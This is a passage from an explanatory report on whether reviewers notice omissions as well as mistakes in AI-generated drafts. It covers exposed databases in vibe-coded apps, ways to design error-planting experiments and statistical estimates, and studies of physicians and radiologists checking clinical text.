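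The flaw also shows that the standard categories are unreliable for counting omissions. GCVE (2025), another public vulnerability database, lists it under "Incorrect Authorization", which *BaxBench* defines as performing an authorization check incorrectly. Palmer's technical write-up, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), instead describes default rules that were insufficient and did not match what the applications were meant to do. PT Security calls the rules "missing or misconfigured". Some of the applications probably had no rule, and others had one that was too loose.

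### The Moltbook exposure

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and talk to one another, became popular very quickly in early 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that anyone on the internet could read from and write to its core systems without logging in. The security company Wiz reported the problem, and its disclosure, *Hacking Moltbook*, lists private messages, 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens (which work like passwords for software) among the exposed data.

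Moltbook should have had row-level security, the type of database protection used in Lovable's applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* quotes Wiz's explanation that the site's public database key would have been safe with row-level security, but that "this critical line of defense was missing". This is a clearer omission than Lovable's, where the protection existed but was too weak.

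Matt Schlicht, who created Moltbook, had posted that he "didn't write one line of code" for the site, according to SecurityBrief UK. His post doesn't show whether he or anyone else read the code or checked the database settings before launch, and there seems to be no public account of a review.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Wiz found the flaw in a simple security review that did not involve breaking in. Moltbook secured the database within hours of the report. The omission was evidently not hard for a specialist to find. Someone who knows this type of database can check whether row-level security is in place, but using the site normally would not prompt anyone else to check.

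Neither case shows how often reviewers fail to notice a missing check. Both became public because the flaw reached a live application and someone outside found it. If another developer had noticed the missing rule and added it before launch, there would be no catalogue entry or news story. Published incidents also overrepresent errors that leave the application working. If a mistake had stopped Moltbook from loading, its creator would have seen it immediately and fixed it, and Wiz would have had nothing to report.

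## How to measure whether reviewers notice an omission

Audits of AI notes and reports of exposed databases don't show how many omissions reviewers missed, so researchers plant errors to measure this. Omissions are much harder to plant than mistakes, and a comparison between the two can go wrong in several other ways.

### Three versions of one draft

Suppose researchers start with a correct summary of the zelprimide trial, including a sentence stating that the trial excluded people with heart disease. They plant an omission in one copy by deleting that sentence. In a second copy, they plant a mistake by changing the sentence to state that the trial included these people. They leave a third copy unchanged. Each reviewer sees only one version of this summary, so nobody can find the error by remembering the correct text. Each reviewer sees the other versions in other summaries.

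An omission and a mistake about the same fact match in subject and position, but they may still differ in severity. A doctor who is wrongly told that a trial included people with heart disease may prescribe more confidently than one who is told nothing about it. Researchers therefore need independent raters to judge how much harm each error could do, and should discard pairs whose ratings differ widely.

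The error-free copies show how often reviewers raise false alarms. Researchers should count these separately for mistakes and omissions, because reviewers may report one more readily than the other. Suppose a study gets these results:

| | Mistakes | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers report the error when it is there | 60% | 40% |
| Reviewers report such an error in an error-free summary | 20% | 5% |
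| Ability to tell the two apart (d′) | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The last row uses a standard measure, d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A reviewer who flags drafts at random scores zero. The reviewers in this example catch more mistakes than omissions, partly because they report mistakes more freely, including ones that aren't there. But they are slightly better at telling a summary with an omission from a complete one than at telling a summary with a mistake from an accurate one.

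In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions. But Litvak did not measure false positives, so the system that caught 71 may have reported more problems overall, whether or not they were real.

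When researchers cannot prove that a text has no errors, as with a published paper, they can check the mistakes a reviewer reports. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers examined 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had reported in 60 AI research papers and confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. Together, the figures show how often the checker's reports were correct and what share of known mistakes it found, although precision also depends on how many errors the papers contained.

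Fox and colleagues also tested AI reviewers on pairs of notes, checking whether a reviewer scored the note with the error lower than the same note without it. A reviewer who guessed would get half the pairs right. This is a sensitive test of whether a reviewer can perceive the difference at all, but a doctor at work has only one draft, so the paired score is an upper limit on what that doctor would catch.

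### Making a fact disappear

To plant an omission, researchers need a note that is complete to begin with, and clinicians' own notes may not be. All 98 that Fox and colleagues examined disagreed with their transcripts. The British notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies that could affect how someone understood or treated the patient, and the American notes averaged 7.1. Clinicians might forgive many of these, because the auditor was an AI model applying a strict standard and the British notes are brief by design. But if researchers deleted one fact from such a note, reviewers could correctly report ten other problems that were already there.

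Fox and colleagues, who sell software for evaluating AI, therefore built their standard from the transcripts. An AI model read each transcript without seeing any note and listed the facts that a complete note should include, with a supporting quotation for each. They then used other AI checks to find unsupported or trivial items. On real recordings, the first version sometimes produced definite statements from garbled speech, and 19 of 57 lists failed the checks. After corrections, four failed.

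The team tested this method on consultations they had invented and already had human-written lists for. On the 27 consultations that passed the checks, the AI lists recovered 646 of 650 facts. They also included 13 important facts missing from the human lists, so even people who invent a consultation can leave things out when they list its contents.

An AI model then used the fact lists to repair the clinicians' notes. The repaired notes may still lack facts that the lists also lack, and 17 of the 98 still failed the strictest check. If a reviewer reports a fact that is missing from both the note and its list, the experiment wrongly counts the report as a false alarm.

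Deleting a fact from a repaired note can mean removing it from several places, because clinical notes repeat some facts. A doctor may record a finding under the examination and mention it again when explaining the diagnosis. Of 1,791 facts in the notes, 574 (32%) appeared in more than one place, as did just over half of the critical details that a scribe could easily get wrong.

Fox and colleagues made 126 attempts to remove every statement of a fact, and a panel of AI models accepted only 71 (56%). The panel rejected the other 55 for these reasons, and some failed on more than one:

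| Why the panel rejected the edited note | Notes |
|---|---|
| Some trace of the fact remained | 29 |
| The note no longer read naturally | 28 |
| Another fact had disappeared as well | 18 |
| Some of the deleted text did not state the fact | 15 |

In an earlier version of the benchmark, part of a deleted finding remained in the doctor's impression as "No clinical signs of pulmonary oedema today". Clumsy cuts give the reviewer a clue, like the gap in the circle in the search experiments. One deletion left "onset Sunday evening.; nausea settling." until a later step corrected the punctuation.

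Some attempts to remove information failed because the target contained several facts, such as a patient's "past surgical and medical history". Fox and colleagues left the rejected notes out of the benchmark and suggest that a future version could avoid this problem by removing only single statements.

The panel accepted more of the partial removals (114 of 151), in which the main statement of a fact disappears but a trace stays elsewhere. The benchmark that Fox and colleagues used for testing also includes pairs from an earlier version, for a total of 293 omissions. Of these, 150 are complete, 86 leave a fragment of the fact, and 57 leave a full restatement, usually under another heading. These 57 are borderline cases, like the allergy in the first section that was missing from its own heading but mentioned elsewhere.

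The test set also has 112 error-free notes and 202 mistakes, which are false additions or alterations. To make an alteration, Fox and colleagues changed a single passage. If the note stated the fact twice, the two statements might contradict each other, and a reviewer could notice the conflict without the transcript. Repetition also makes an omission harder to create.

### Grading how serious the errors are

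Researchers can match errors for severity only if graders agree on what is severe. Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the same 171 details as critical, supporting or peripheral. The models gave the same grade 66% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.18. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 58.7% agreement. One model was also consistently harsher, grading as critical 37 of the 52 details that the other graded as supporting.

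Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric. An error is critical if the next clinician might do something different because of it, or if it removes a safety net such as an allergy warning. It is supporting if it only weakens the note as a record, and peripheral otherwise. Graders who can't decide between two grades choose the lower one. With this rubric, agreement between two models rose to 0.66. In a harder test, closer to the original comparison, agreement was between 0.50 and 0.56, so the rubric accounts for much of the rise but probably not all of it. Two clinicians graded 32 errors between them. They matched the rubric-based grade on 25 and were never more than one grade away.

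Fox and colleagues did not match the omissions and mistakes in their benchmark for severity. At least 93% of the mistakes are graded critical, compared with 52% of the omissions. If reviewers find serious errors more easily, they will do better on the mistakes for that reason alone. Severity doesn't fully explain the results for AI reviewers, because the best of the simple designs still did much worse on critical omissions than on mistakes. Anyone who tests human reviewers on these notes should first select omissions and mistakes of similar severity.

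### How many judgements a study needs

Many studies of reviewers are small, and a small study can easily miss a real difference. Researchers usually plan for a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance (the study's power) of detecting one that does. For two detection rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the approximate number of independent judgements needed for each type of error is:

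n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, counted in both directions, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If reviewers catch 30% of omissions and 60% of mistakes, the part in square brackets is 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45, so n = 7.84 × 0.45 ÷ 0.09, or about 40 judgements for each type of error. If they catch 30% and 40%, the part in brackets is still 0.45, but the squared difference falls from 0.09 to 0.01, so the study needs about 350.

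A study with 40 judgements of each type would have only about a 15% chance of detecting that smaller gap, so finding no significant difference between omissions and mistakes would be weak evidence that people notice both equally well.

The judgements must also be independent, and 350 judgements from ten doctors are not, because a careful doctor tends to catch more errors than a hurried one. If each doctor makes 35 judgements about omissions, and judgements by the same doctor have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides the total by 1 + (35 − 1) × 0.1 = 4.4. The 350 judgements then provide as much information as about 80 independent ones. If a different group of doctors judged the mistakes, the study could reliably distinguish a rate of 30% only from a rate of about 51% or more. Having the same doctors judge both types removes much of this problem, because a careful doctor raises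 both rates.

The number of notes matters as well as the number of doctors. An omission that one reviewer misses may be hard for everyone to notice, so showing a single note to 350 doctors reveals little about omissions in general. Fox and colleagues allowed for a similar problem by treating all the notes from one consultation as a single group in their statistical tests.

A study also needs enough error-free notes to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. In one test, an AI checker that Fox and colleagues had designed wrongly flagged one of 47 error-free notes (2.1%; 95% confidence interval 0.4% to 11.1%).

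### Rare errors and reviewers who expect them

Two-thirds of the drafts in the three-version design contain an error, but 15.4% of notes in the scribe census had an upheld omission. People tend to miss a larger share of targets, such as weapons in luggage X-rays, when the targets are rare, so an experiment with this many errors may overestimate how well reviewers do in practice.

A reviewer's reports are also less likely to be right when omissions are rare. Suppose a doctor catches 40% of omissions and raises false alarms on 10% of complete notes. If half the notes have an omission, 80% of the doctor's reports will be right. If only 15.4% of the notes have one, 42% of the reports will be right. A doctor who learns that most suspicions are wrong may check less carefully.

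Making errors as rare in a study as they are in real work takes a lot of reviewers' time. To collect 350 judgements of notes with omissions when 15.4% of notes have one, researchers would need about 2,300 reviews. At three minutes each, that is more than 110 hours of doctors' time, not counting any extra reviews needed to account for differences between doctors.

Reviewers also behave differently when they know that someone has planted errors. In the life-support experiment described earlier, students who had already seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis were much less likely to accept another. A reviewer who finds a planted omission in the second note may look for omissions in the next twenty. Researchers can limit this by planting few errors per person, varying the order, and separately analysing the first error each reviewer meets.

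Instructions matter for the same reason. A doctor deciding whether to sign a note must think to look for omissions, whereas a doctor asked "Is anything missing?" is prompted to look. A presence check, such as asking whether the note mentions the patient's allergy, is an even stronger prompt. Fox and colleagues make a related distinction for physicians checking their own work. They call the result an endorsement if the physician could see the verdict and didn't object, and they treat only blinded judgements as measurements.

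Planted errors may be unrealistic. Each test note in Fox and colleagues' benchmark lacks one fact by design, but real notes are incomplete in several places. Their most elaborate AI checker flagged an average of 1.1 missing facts per constructed note and 2.0 per real note. Litvak did not establish whether the errors planted in that study resembled those in real papers.

### Reviewing with or without the source

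Published detection rates for people range from about 25% to 92%, according to Fox and colleagues, partly because some reviewers had the source document and others did not. Testing reviewers without the source suits situations such as a doctor reading another hospital's summary, but the results depend heavily on which errors the researchers planted. If most planted mistakes are absurd, like a fall of 64 migraine days per month, and most omissions are obscure, mistakes will seem easier to notice. Planting subtle mistakes and obvious omissions will have the opposite effect.

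Before the study, experts who have never seen the source can sort the planted errors into those a good reviewer could suspect without it and those nobody could. The researchers can then compare omissions and mistakes within each group. Errors that nobody could suspect don't test reviewers' attention, but researchers can still use them to measure how much the source helps.

When reviewers have the source, time becomes their main constraint. A reviewer can compare a whole report with its summary in an hour but not in two minutes. A study should therefore give reviewers about as much time as they would have at work and record how long they spend. Otherwise, it will measure what reviewers can notice instead of what they usually notice.

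### Estimating omissions that nobody planted

Nobody knows the total number of omissions in a real draft, but two reviewers can produce an estimate using capture–recapture, a method that comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch has marks. Software engineers have used the method since the 1990s to estimate how many faults remain after people inspect a program or its design.

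Suppose Ana finds six omissions in a summary, Ben finds five, and three are on both lists. Ana found three of Ben's five, which suggests that she finds about 60% of omissions. If her six are 60% of the total, the total is ten. In general, the estimate is:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Here *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of omissions each reviewer found and *m* is the number both found, so the estimated total is N = 6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10. Together they found eight different omissions (6 + 5 − 3), which leaves an estimated two that neither found.

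The estimate assumes that Ana and Ben worked separately, that the summary stayed the same, that every omission was equally easy to find, and that everything they reported was a real omission. Somebody must also decide which of their reports match, for example whether Ana's "no heart warning" and Ben's "exclusion criteria missing" describe the same omission. The estimate is 10 with three matches, 15 with two, and 7.5 with four.

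Omissions are rarely equally easy to find. Suppose a summary has ten omissions, and each of two reviewers has a 90% chance of noticing each of five obvious ones and a 10% chance of noticing each of the other five. On average each reviewer finds five, and they have 4.1 in common (5 × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1²). The formula estimates the total as 5 × 5 ÷ 4.1, or about 6.1. The reviewers have found 5.9 between them, so they would conclude that almost none are left when about four remain. The estimate is too low because both reviewers tend to find the same obvious omissions, and this overlap makes them seem more thorough than they are.

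Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report this kind of underestimate and propose correcting it with a factor based on experience. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes four versions of the method, which differ in whether they let faults vary in how easy they are to find and reviewers vary in skill. The simple formula allows only reviewers' skill to vary.

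*A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) recommends allowing for differences in difficulty with the jackknife method. Its simplest form takes the number of different omissions found and adds (*k* − 1) ÷ *k* times the number that only one reviewer found, where *k* is the number of reviewers. With two reviewers, the example above gives 5.9 + 1.8 ÷ 2 = 6.8. With four, it gives about 7.8, which is closer to ten but still too low. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates, which is more than most hospitals or law firms could assign to one draft.

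Other failures push the estimate up. If Ana and Ben read different halves of the source, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be far too high. If the lists have nothing in common, the formula has no answer. False alarms also raise the estimate, because an omission that one reviewer imagines rarely appears on the other's list. In a test on real requirements documents written by students, *Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* found that the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but still useful for deciding whether to inspect a document again.

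Capture–recapture also cannot count an omission that would never occur to either reviewer. Two headache specialists might both look for the heart caveat but not ask whether one hospital's results were missing. A third headache specialist would probably not help much, but a reviewer with different training, or one who starts from the report instead of the summary, is more likely to find what they missed.

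## Experiments in which people review AI-written text

Biro and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether people miss omissions more often than mistakes, in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They gave physicians AI drafts containing both kinds of error and recorded what the physicians sent. The drafts were replies to messages from a patient portal, a website or app that patients use to write to their doctors. More than 100 health systems already use AI to help answer these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

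### Twenty physicians and four planted errors

The 20 participants were practising primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each of them read 18 patient messages with an AI-generated reply to each, and edited the replies before "sending" them to the fictional patients. Four of the 18 replies contained a planted error:

- One misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination.
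- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One gave general advice about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that needs hospital treatment.

The misspelling and the outdated guidance are mistakes. The other two are omissions in that the reply should have told the patient to get urgent care and did not.

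Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. According to Medical Economics, five physicians caught the missed ketoacidosis, so 15 did not. The numbers for the other three errors were probably at the lower end of the range. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed 66.6% of the erroneous drafts on average, or about 53 of the 80 chances to catch one. If 15 physicians missed the ketoacidosis, the lowest total the range allows is 54, with 13 missing each of the other errors.

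The table uses these likely counts. With only 20 physicians, the confidence intervals are wide.

| Planted error | Type | Physicians who corrected it | Detection rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled medicine | Mistake | Probably 7 of 20 | 35% (18% to 57%) |
| Outdated vaccination guidance | Mistake | Probably 7 of 20 | 35% (18% to 57%) |
| Missed signs of a blood clot | Omission | Probably 7 of 20 | 35% (18% to 57%) |
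| Missed ketoacidosis | Omission | 5 of 20 | 25% (11% to 47%) |

By these counts, the physicians corrected 14 of 40 mistakes (35%) and 12 of 40 omissions (30%). That agrees with Fox and colleagues, who put both rates at about a quarter to a third.

Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent each erroneous draft without changing a word. Since 13 to 15 physicians left each error in place, four to eight must have edited the draft but missed the error or not corrected it properly.

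Biro and colleagues judged the physicians by the replies they sent, which are what matters to a patient but only roughly measure what a reviewer noticed. A physician who deleted the draft and wrote a new reply would have corrected the error without necessarily seeing it. Another might have doubted that the patient had a stomach virus and added "call us if this gets worse", which is probably too weak a response to ketoacidosis to count as a correction. This second problem affects omissions more, because advice to get help can be more or less urgent, whereas a misspelled medicine is either corrected or not.

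In a survey afterwards, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use and 90% that they were trustworthy. Only one of the 20 had corrected all four errors, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had sent a patient an error. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, and that a plausible answer stops people from thinking of other diagnoses. The second explanation fits the ketoacidosis reply, which already contained a diagnosis, much as the shortened fault trees already contained a list of causes.

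### What a study of this size can reveal

The gap of five percentage points between mistakes and omissions could easily be due to chance. If all 80 judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in physicians' detection rates would run from about 25 points higher for mistakes to about 15 points higher for omissions.

The study would probably have missed a difference large enough to matter in a clinic. If physicians in general caught 35% of mistakes and 20% of omissions, a study with 40 judgements of each type would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in three. It would have the usual 80% chance of finding one only if physicians caught about 10% of omissions or fewer. Detecting a difference between 35% and 25% would take more than 160 physicians if each reviewed two errors of each type.

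The bigger problem is that the study had only two errors of each type, and adding physicians would not solve that. If the misspelled medicine had been a common one with an obvious typo, many more physicians might have caught it, and the study would have seemed to show that mistakes are easier to notice.

The result also depends on how the errors are classified. Under the test in the first section, an error is an omission if the reviewer only needs to add words to fix it. The ketoacidosis reply is not an omission by that test, because a physician would have to delete the advice about stomach viruses as well as add a warning. If it counts as a mistake, the physicians corrected about 19 of 60 mistakes (32%) and seven of 20 omissions (35%), which reverses the small difference.

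The errors probably differed in severity too. A missed blood clot or ketoacidosis can kill a patient, whereas a misspelled medicine may do no harm if the pharmacist or patient can tell what it should be. If reviewers notice serious errors more easily, the physicians should have caught the omissions more often, but they caught both kinds of error at similar rates. They may therefore be worse at noticing omissions than mistakes of equal severity.

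### The claim that people do not share the weakness

Fox and colleagues found that AI reviewers were far better at noticing mistakes than omissions. They cite Biro's results as a sign that human reviewers do not share this asymmetry, which one of their headings states outright, and they conclude that people miss omissions "but not selectively". They call the comparison "indicative only" because they did not test people themselves and Biro's physicians had a different task and different texts.

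The data support a modest version of the claim. In one of the tests by Fox and colleagues, an AI reviewer asked to check for both kinds of error flagged 59% of notes with a planted mistake and 5% of notes with a planted omission, a ratio of about 12 to one. If physicians who caught 35% of mistakes had the same weakness, they would have caught about 3% of omissions, or roughly one in 40. Biro's physicians caught at least ten in 40, even if the count for the blood clot was at the low end of its range. People are very unlikely to have a weakness that large, at least for omissions like these.

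Four errors are too few to support the stronger claim that people miss mistakes and omissions equally often. Inattention may also have made the two rates look more alike than they would among careful readers. Suppose physicians send 40% of drafts without really reading them, and catch 60% of mistakes and 40% of omissions in the drafts they do read. Overall, they would catch 36% of mistakes and 24% of omissions, a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

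The kind of omission matters more than any of these numbers. A physician who reads a patient message describing a child with the signs of ketoacidosis can think of the diagnosis without help from the draft. The message is short, and the physician knows from medical training which part of it is important, just as the headache specialist in the zelprimide example expects a heart warning for any drug that narrows blood vessels. By the structural argument, these omissions should be among the easiest to notice, but two-thirds or more of the physicians missed them.

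Biro's experiment did not test the harder case, in which the missing fact is one of several hundred in a long document and the reader's training would not lead them to expect it. A study of physicians reviewing summaries of hospital records could therefore find that they notice omissions and mistakes at very different rates without contradicting its results.

All 20 physicians had AI drafts, so it is also unclear how many would have recognised the emergencies from the patients' messages alone. If nearly all would have, the drafts did a lot of harm. If only six or seven would have, the omissions were just hard to notice, and the physicians might have sent the same advice without AI.

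### Radiologists looking for missing words

A second experiment measured how often people detected each kind of error, although it used human-written texts. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) mainly studied how well the AI model DeepSeek-R1 could proofread Chinese radiology reports. For comparison, they had 12 radiologists read 100 of the reports: four seniors, four attending radiologists (qualified specialists) and four residents (doctors still training in the specialty). Clinical experts had planted 64 errors across 50 of these reports, and the other 50 were free of errors.

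The table shows the percentage of planted errors that each group found, calculated from the individual results that Shen and colleagues publish.

| Type of error (number planted) | Seniors | Attendings | Residents | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission (12) | 75% | 67% | 44% | 62% |
| Insertion of a wrong word or phrase (8) | 88% | 59% | 41% | 63% |
| Spelling (14) | 77% | 64% | 54% | 65% |
| Confusion of sides, such as left for right (18) | 88% | 75% | 57% | 73% |
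| Other, such as wrong dates or units (12) | 77% | 65% | 23% | 55% |

The radiologists found about the same share of omissions (61.8%) and insertions (62.5%). Compared with omissions, their detection rate was 11 points higher for confused sides and seven points lower for the "other" group. Detection rates therefore varied more between types of mistake than between omissions and mistakes overall, of which the radiologists found 65%. The paper's abstract gives one resident's detection rate for omissions as 25%, but the detailed results, which the table follows, give 42%. Using the lower figure would reduce the overall detection rate for omissions by only about one point.

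As in Biro's experiment, the number of distinct errors is small. Twelve radiologists each looked for 12 omissions, which makes 144 judgements, but one unusually hard omission would lower every radiologist's detection rate. Shen and colleagues describe their comparisons by error type as exploratory for this reason.

The omissions in this experiment were also unusually visible. A radiology report has a findings section, which describes what the images show, and an impression, which gives the conclusion. In one of the paper's examples of an omission, the findings describe thickened, fluid-filled sinuses, but the impression is "Normal study". A reader can see the conflict by comparing the two sections, a few lines apart. In another example, the report has "fracture" where it should have "no fracture". Omitting "no" makes the statement false, so the reader has a wrong claim to notice, not just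 missing information.

These omissions are like the circle with a gap in the search experiments, because the missing part leaves a mark. Fox and colleagues also describe them as easier to find than a fact that is missing from the text entirely. The radiologists did not have the images either, so they could not have noticed a finding that the report never mentioned. Reviewers of an AI summary often have to find omissions of that kind.

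Still, the sinus example is much like reviewing a summary on a very small scale, since the impression summarises the findings and the reader has all of them on the same page. If qualified specialists miss a third of the omissions in those conditions, doctors would probably not do better with a source of several hundred sentences.

Experience helped reviewers notice omissions, as it did for the mechanics who looked at fault trees. Seniors found 75% of omissions and residents found 44%. But this 31-point gap was much smaller than the gaps for insertions (47 points) and miscellaneous errors (54 points), so there is no sign that experience is especially useful for noticing what is missing.

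Shen and colleagues divided the radiologists into two groups of six, to match two ways of instructing the AI model, one without examples and one with six example reports. The second group found 70% of all errors, compared with 59% for the first. Nearly all of the difference was in mistakes. The second group found 92 of 108 confusions of left and right, compared with 66 for the first, but only 45 of 72 omissions, compared with 44. If the second group also worked from the examples, as the design suggests, the examples taught people to look for confusions of left and right but did not help them find omissions. That would resemble the flight experiment in which training reduced only commission errors. But the groups were made up of different people, and the second group may by chance have had more skilled readers.

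The radiologists reported non-existent errors in only 2% to 8% of the reports. Shen and colleagues do not separate these false alarms by type, so we cannot tell whether the radiologists were quicker to suspect a mistake than an omission. Equal detection rates for the two could therefore still reflect different abilities, as described in the previous section.

### Other experiments with radiology reports

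*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, describes an experiment in which Gertz and colleagues planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right mix-ups in 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, and attendings and residents found 80.0%. The review gives only these overall rates, so the detection rate for omissions may have been very different from the rate for other errors.

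*RadMatch* (2026) instead classifies the errors that radiologists reported. Each report contained zero to seven planted errors, and two of four radiologists read it without knowing how many. The radiologists logged 1,582 errors, of which 57% were hallucinations and 9% omissions. As with the audits of AI notes, these shares depend on how many errors of each kind the texts contained, so detection rates can't be inferred from them alone.

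The same experiment produced two more useful results. The radiologists logged only three errors in 32 readings of the reports with no planted errors, so specialists who know that errors may be present do not necessarily report many where none were planted. Although the researchers intended every planted error to be clinically significant, the radiologists judged 71% of the hallucinations to be insignificant. Researchers' opinions of how serious their own planted errors are thus seem unreliable, which adds to the doubt about whether the omissions and mistakes in Biro's four drafts were comparable.

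### Doctors looking for wrong statements

*MEDEC* (2024), a benchmark of 3,848 clinical texts, is the usual source for how well doctors find mistakes in medical text. Each text is either correct or contains one error. *Medmarks* (2026) lists the types of error as diagnosis, patient management, treatment, medication and the organism that caused an infection.

Two doctors read 569 of the texts without seeing the answers. For each text, they decided whether it contained an error and, if so, suggested a correction. Fox and colleagues report that one doctor had an accuracy of 0.81 on one part of the benchmark and the other had 0.69.

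*MEDEC* contains no omissions. Fox and colleagues point out that every error in it replaces something correct with something incorrect, so a text might name the wrong bacterium but would never leave the bacterium out. The doctors also had no source document, so they had to use their medical knowledge to recognise that the stated diagnosis or drug did not fit the rest of the text.

Accuracy also differs from the detection rate, because it is the share of all texts, correct and incorrect, that the doctor judged rightly. Suppose half of the texts contain an error. A doctor who catches 48% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct texts has an accuracy of 0.69, and so does a doctor who catches 78% of the errors and wrongly flags 40% of the correct texts. Readers therefore can't tell from an accuracy of 0.69 how many errors a doctor would miss. A doctor who never flagged anything would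 have an accuracy of 0.50.

The 12-point difference between the two doctors is another reason for caution. If two doctors can differ that much on the same texts, comparing different doctors across studies will reveal little about omissions and mistakes.

### Why figures from different studies cannot be combined

The table shows why it would be unwise to take the detection rate for mistakes from one study and the rate for omissions from another. It includes a trial by Bedi and colleagues, described in a later section, in which clinicians who had the source found about half of the omissions.

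| Study | Reviewers | What they had in front of them | Mistakes | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians | AI replies and the patients' messages | About 35% corrected | About 30% corrected |
| Shen and colleagues | 12 radiologists | Human-written reports, without the images | 65% found | 62% found |
| *MEDEC* | 2 doctors | Clinical texts, without a source | 81% and 69% of texts judged correctly | None in the texts |
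| Bedi and colleagues | Clinicians | Summaries and their sources | Not comparable | 50.4% found |

Whether doctors seem to notice more mistakes or more omissions depends on which two studies are compared. Comparing the better *MEDEC* doctor with Biro's physicians would suggest that doctors notice 81% of mistakes and 30% of omissions. Comparing Biro's physicians with the radiologists would suggest that doctors notice 35% of mistakes and 62% of omissions.

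The reviewers' instructions probably account for much of the difference. Biro's physicians were answering patients, and finding errors was only part of the job. The radiologists' whole task was to find errors, half of the reports they reviewed contained one, and they knew that researchers were observing them. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the radiologists more careful than usual. Only four of the 18 replies in Biro's experiment contained an error, a rate closer to that of ordinary work, which gives a reader less reason to keep looking.

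Review time also varied. The radiologists in the study by Shen and colleagues took about 110 to 190 seconds per report, whereas the fastest reader in the earlier study by Gertz and colleagues took about 25. Detection rates can differ widely even for a single type of error. Shen and colleagues cite research on head scans in which human readers found between 33% and 69% of factual errors.

Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems, because the same people review both kinds of error under the same conditions. Only two of the four studies in the table allow such a comparison, and in both the detection rates for the two kinds of error were within about five points of each other. This is some evidence against a large general difference, but it is weak evidence about AI summaries of long documents. In one study the omissions were medical emergencies that a physician could recognise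 from a short message, and in the other the omissions often made the report contradict itself.

Fox and colleagues note that no published figure shows how often people notice when a fact is missing from its proper place in a note but appears elsewhere. Their AI reviewers did little better than chance on these cases. People might do badly too, and if so, Fox and colleagues would consider the note's layout part of the problem.

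### Outside medicine

All the detection rates above come from doctors, as do the other human figures that Fox and colleagues collected. Doctors are probably not typical of people who review AI drafts, because clinical notes have fairly standard contents and doctors learn early which questions they must always ask.

A study at the Yale School of Medicine came close to testing how students review AI-written text. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, first-year medical students revised their own clinical notes using AI-generated drafts. The drafts often left out important details, such as how long the patient had had a symptom, but the quality of the students' notes generally did not decline. Two-thirds of the students found the drafts helpful as a first version.

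This suggests that the students did not simply copy the AI's text along with its omissions. But they had an advantage over Biro's physicians because they had already written their own notes. A student whose note gives the duration of a cough only has to keep it. The article gives no detection rates, so it is unclear whether the students handled omissions better or worse than false statements in the same drafts.

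The publishing cases that Axios mentions are all mistakes rather than omissions. The New York Times found invented or wrongly attributed quotations in a book about AI and truth, and a technology reporter lost his job after publishing quotations that an AI system had made up. People can discover an invented quotation by asking the person it names. If an AI system had instead left out the one interview that contradicted a story, the person interviewed might never have complained, leaving other newspapers nothing to report. As with the exposed databases, published cases are a poor guide to which errors reviewers miss.

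If the structural argument holds, experiments in other professions might find that translators have the smallest gap between noticing omissions and noticing mistakes, because they can compare the source and the translation sentence by sentence. Lawyers checking the research in an AI-written brief should have a much larger gap, since they have no single source to compare it with. Journalists would fall between the two, depending on whether they were checking a summary of one meeting or a story with many sources.

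Motivation could matter as much as the type of document. Axios also describes a March 2026 paper that found service workers neglected to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. If that is true of other workplaces, workers could miss more omissions than mistakes even when they are equally able to spot both. Customers will complain about a wrong price, so the worker will hear of the error, but they usually won't complain about a discount they were never told about.

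## Experiments on finding what is missing in code and manuscripts

Most of the detection rates so far come from doctors, but software engineers have been counting what reviewers find since at least the early 1980s. Programs suit these experiments because they often come with a written specification, so researchers can identify omissions by checking the program against it, without asking experts what the program should contain. Journal editors have run similar experiments by planting errors in manuscripts.

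### Reading a program against its specification

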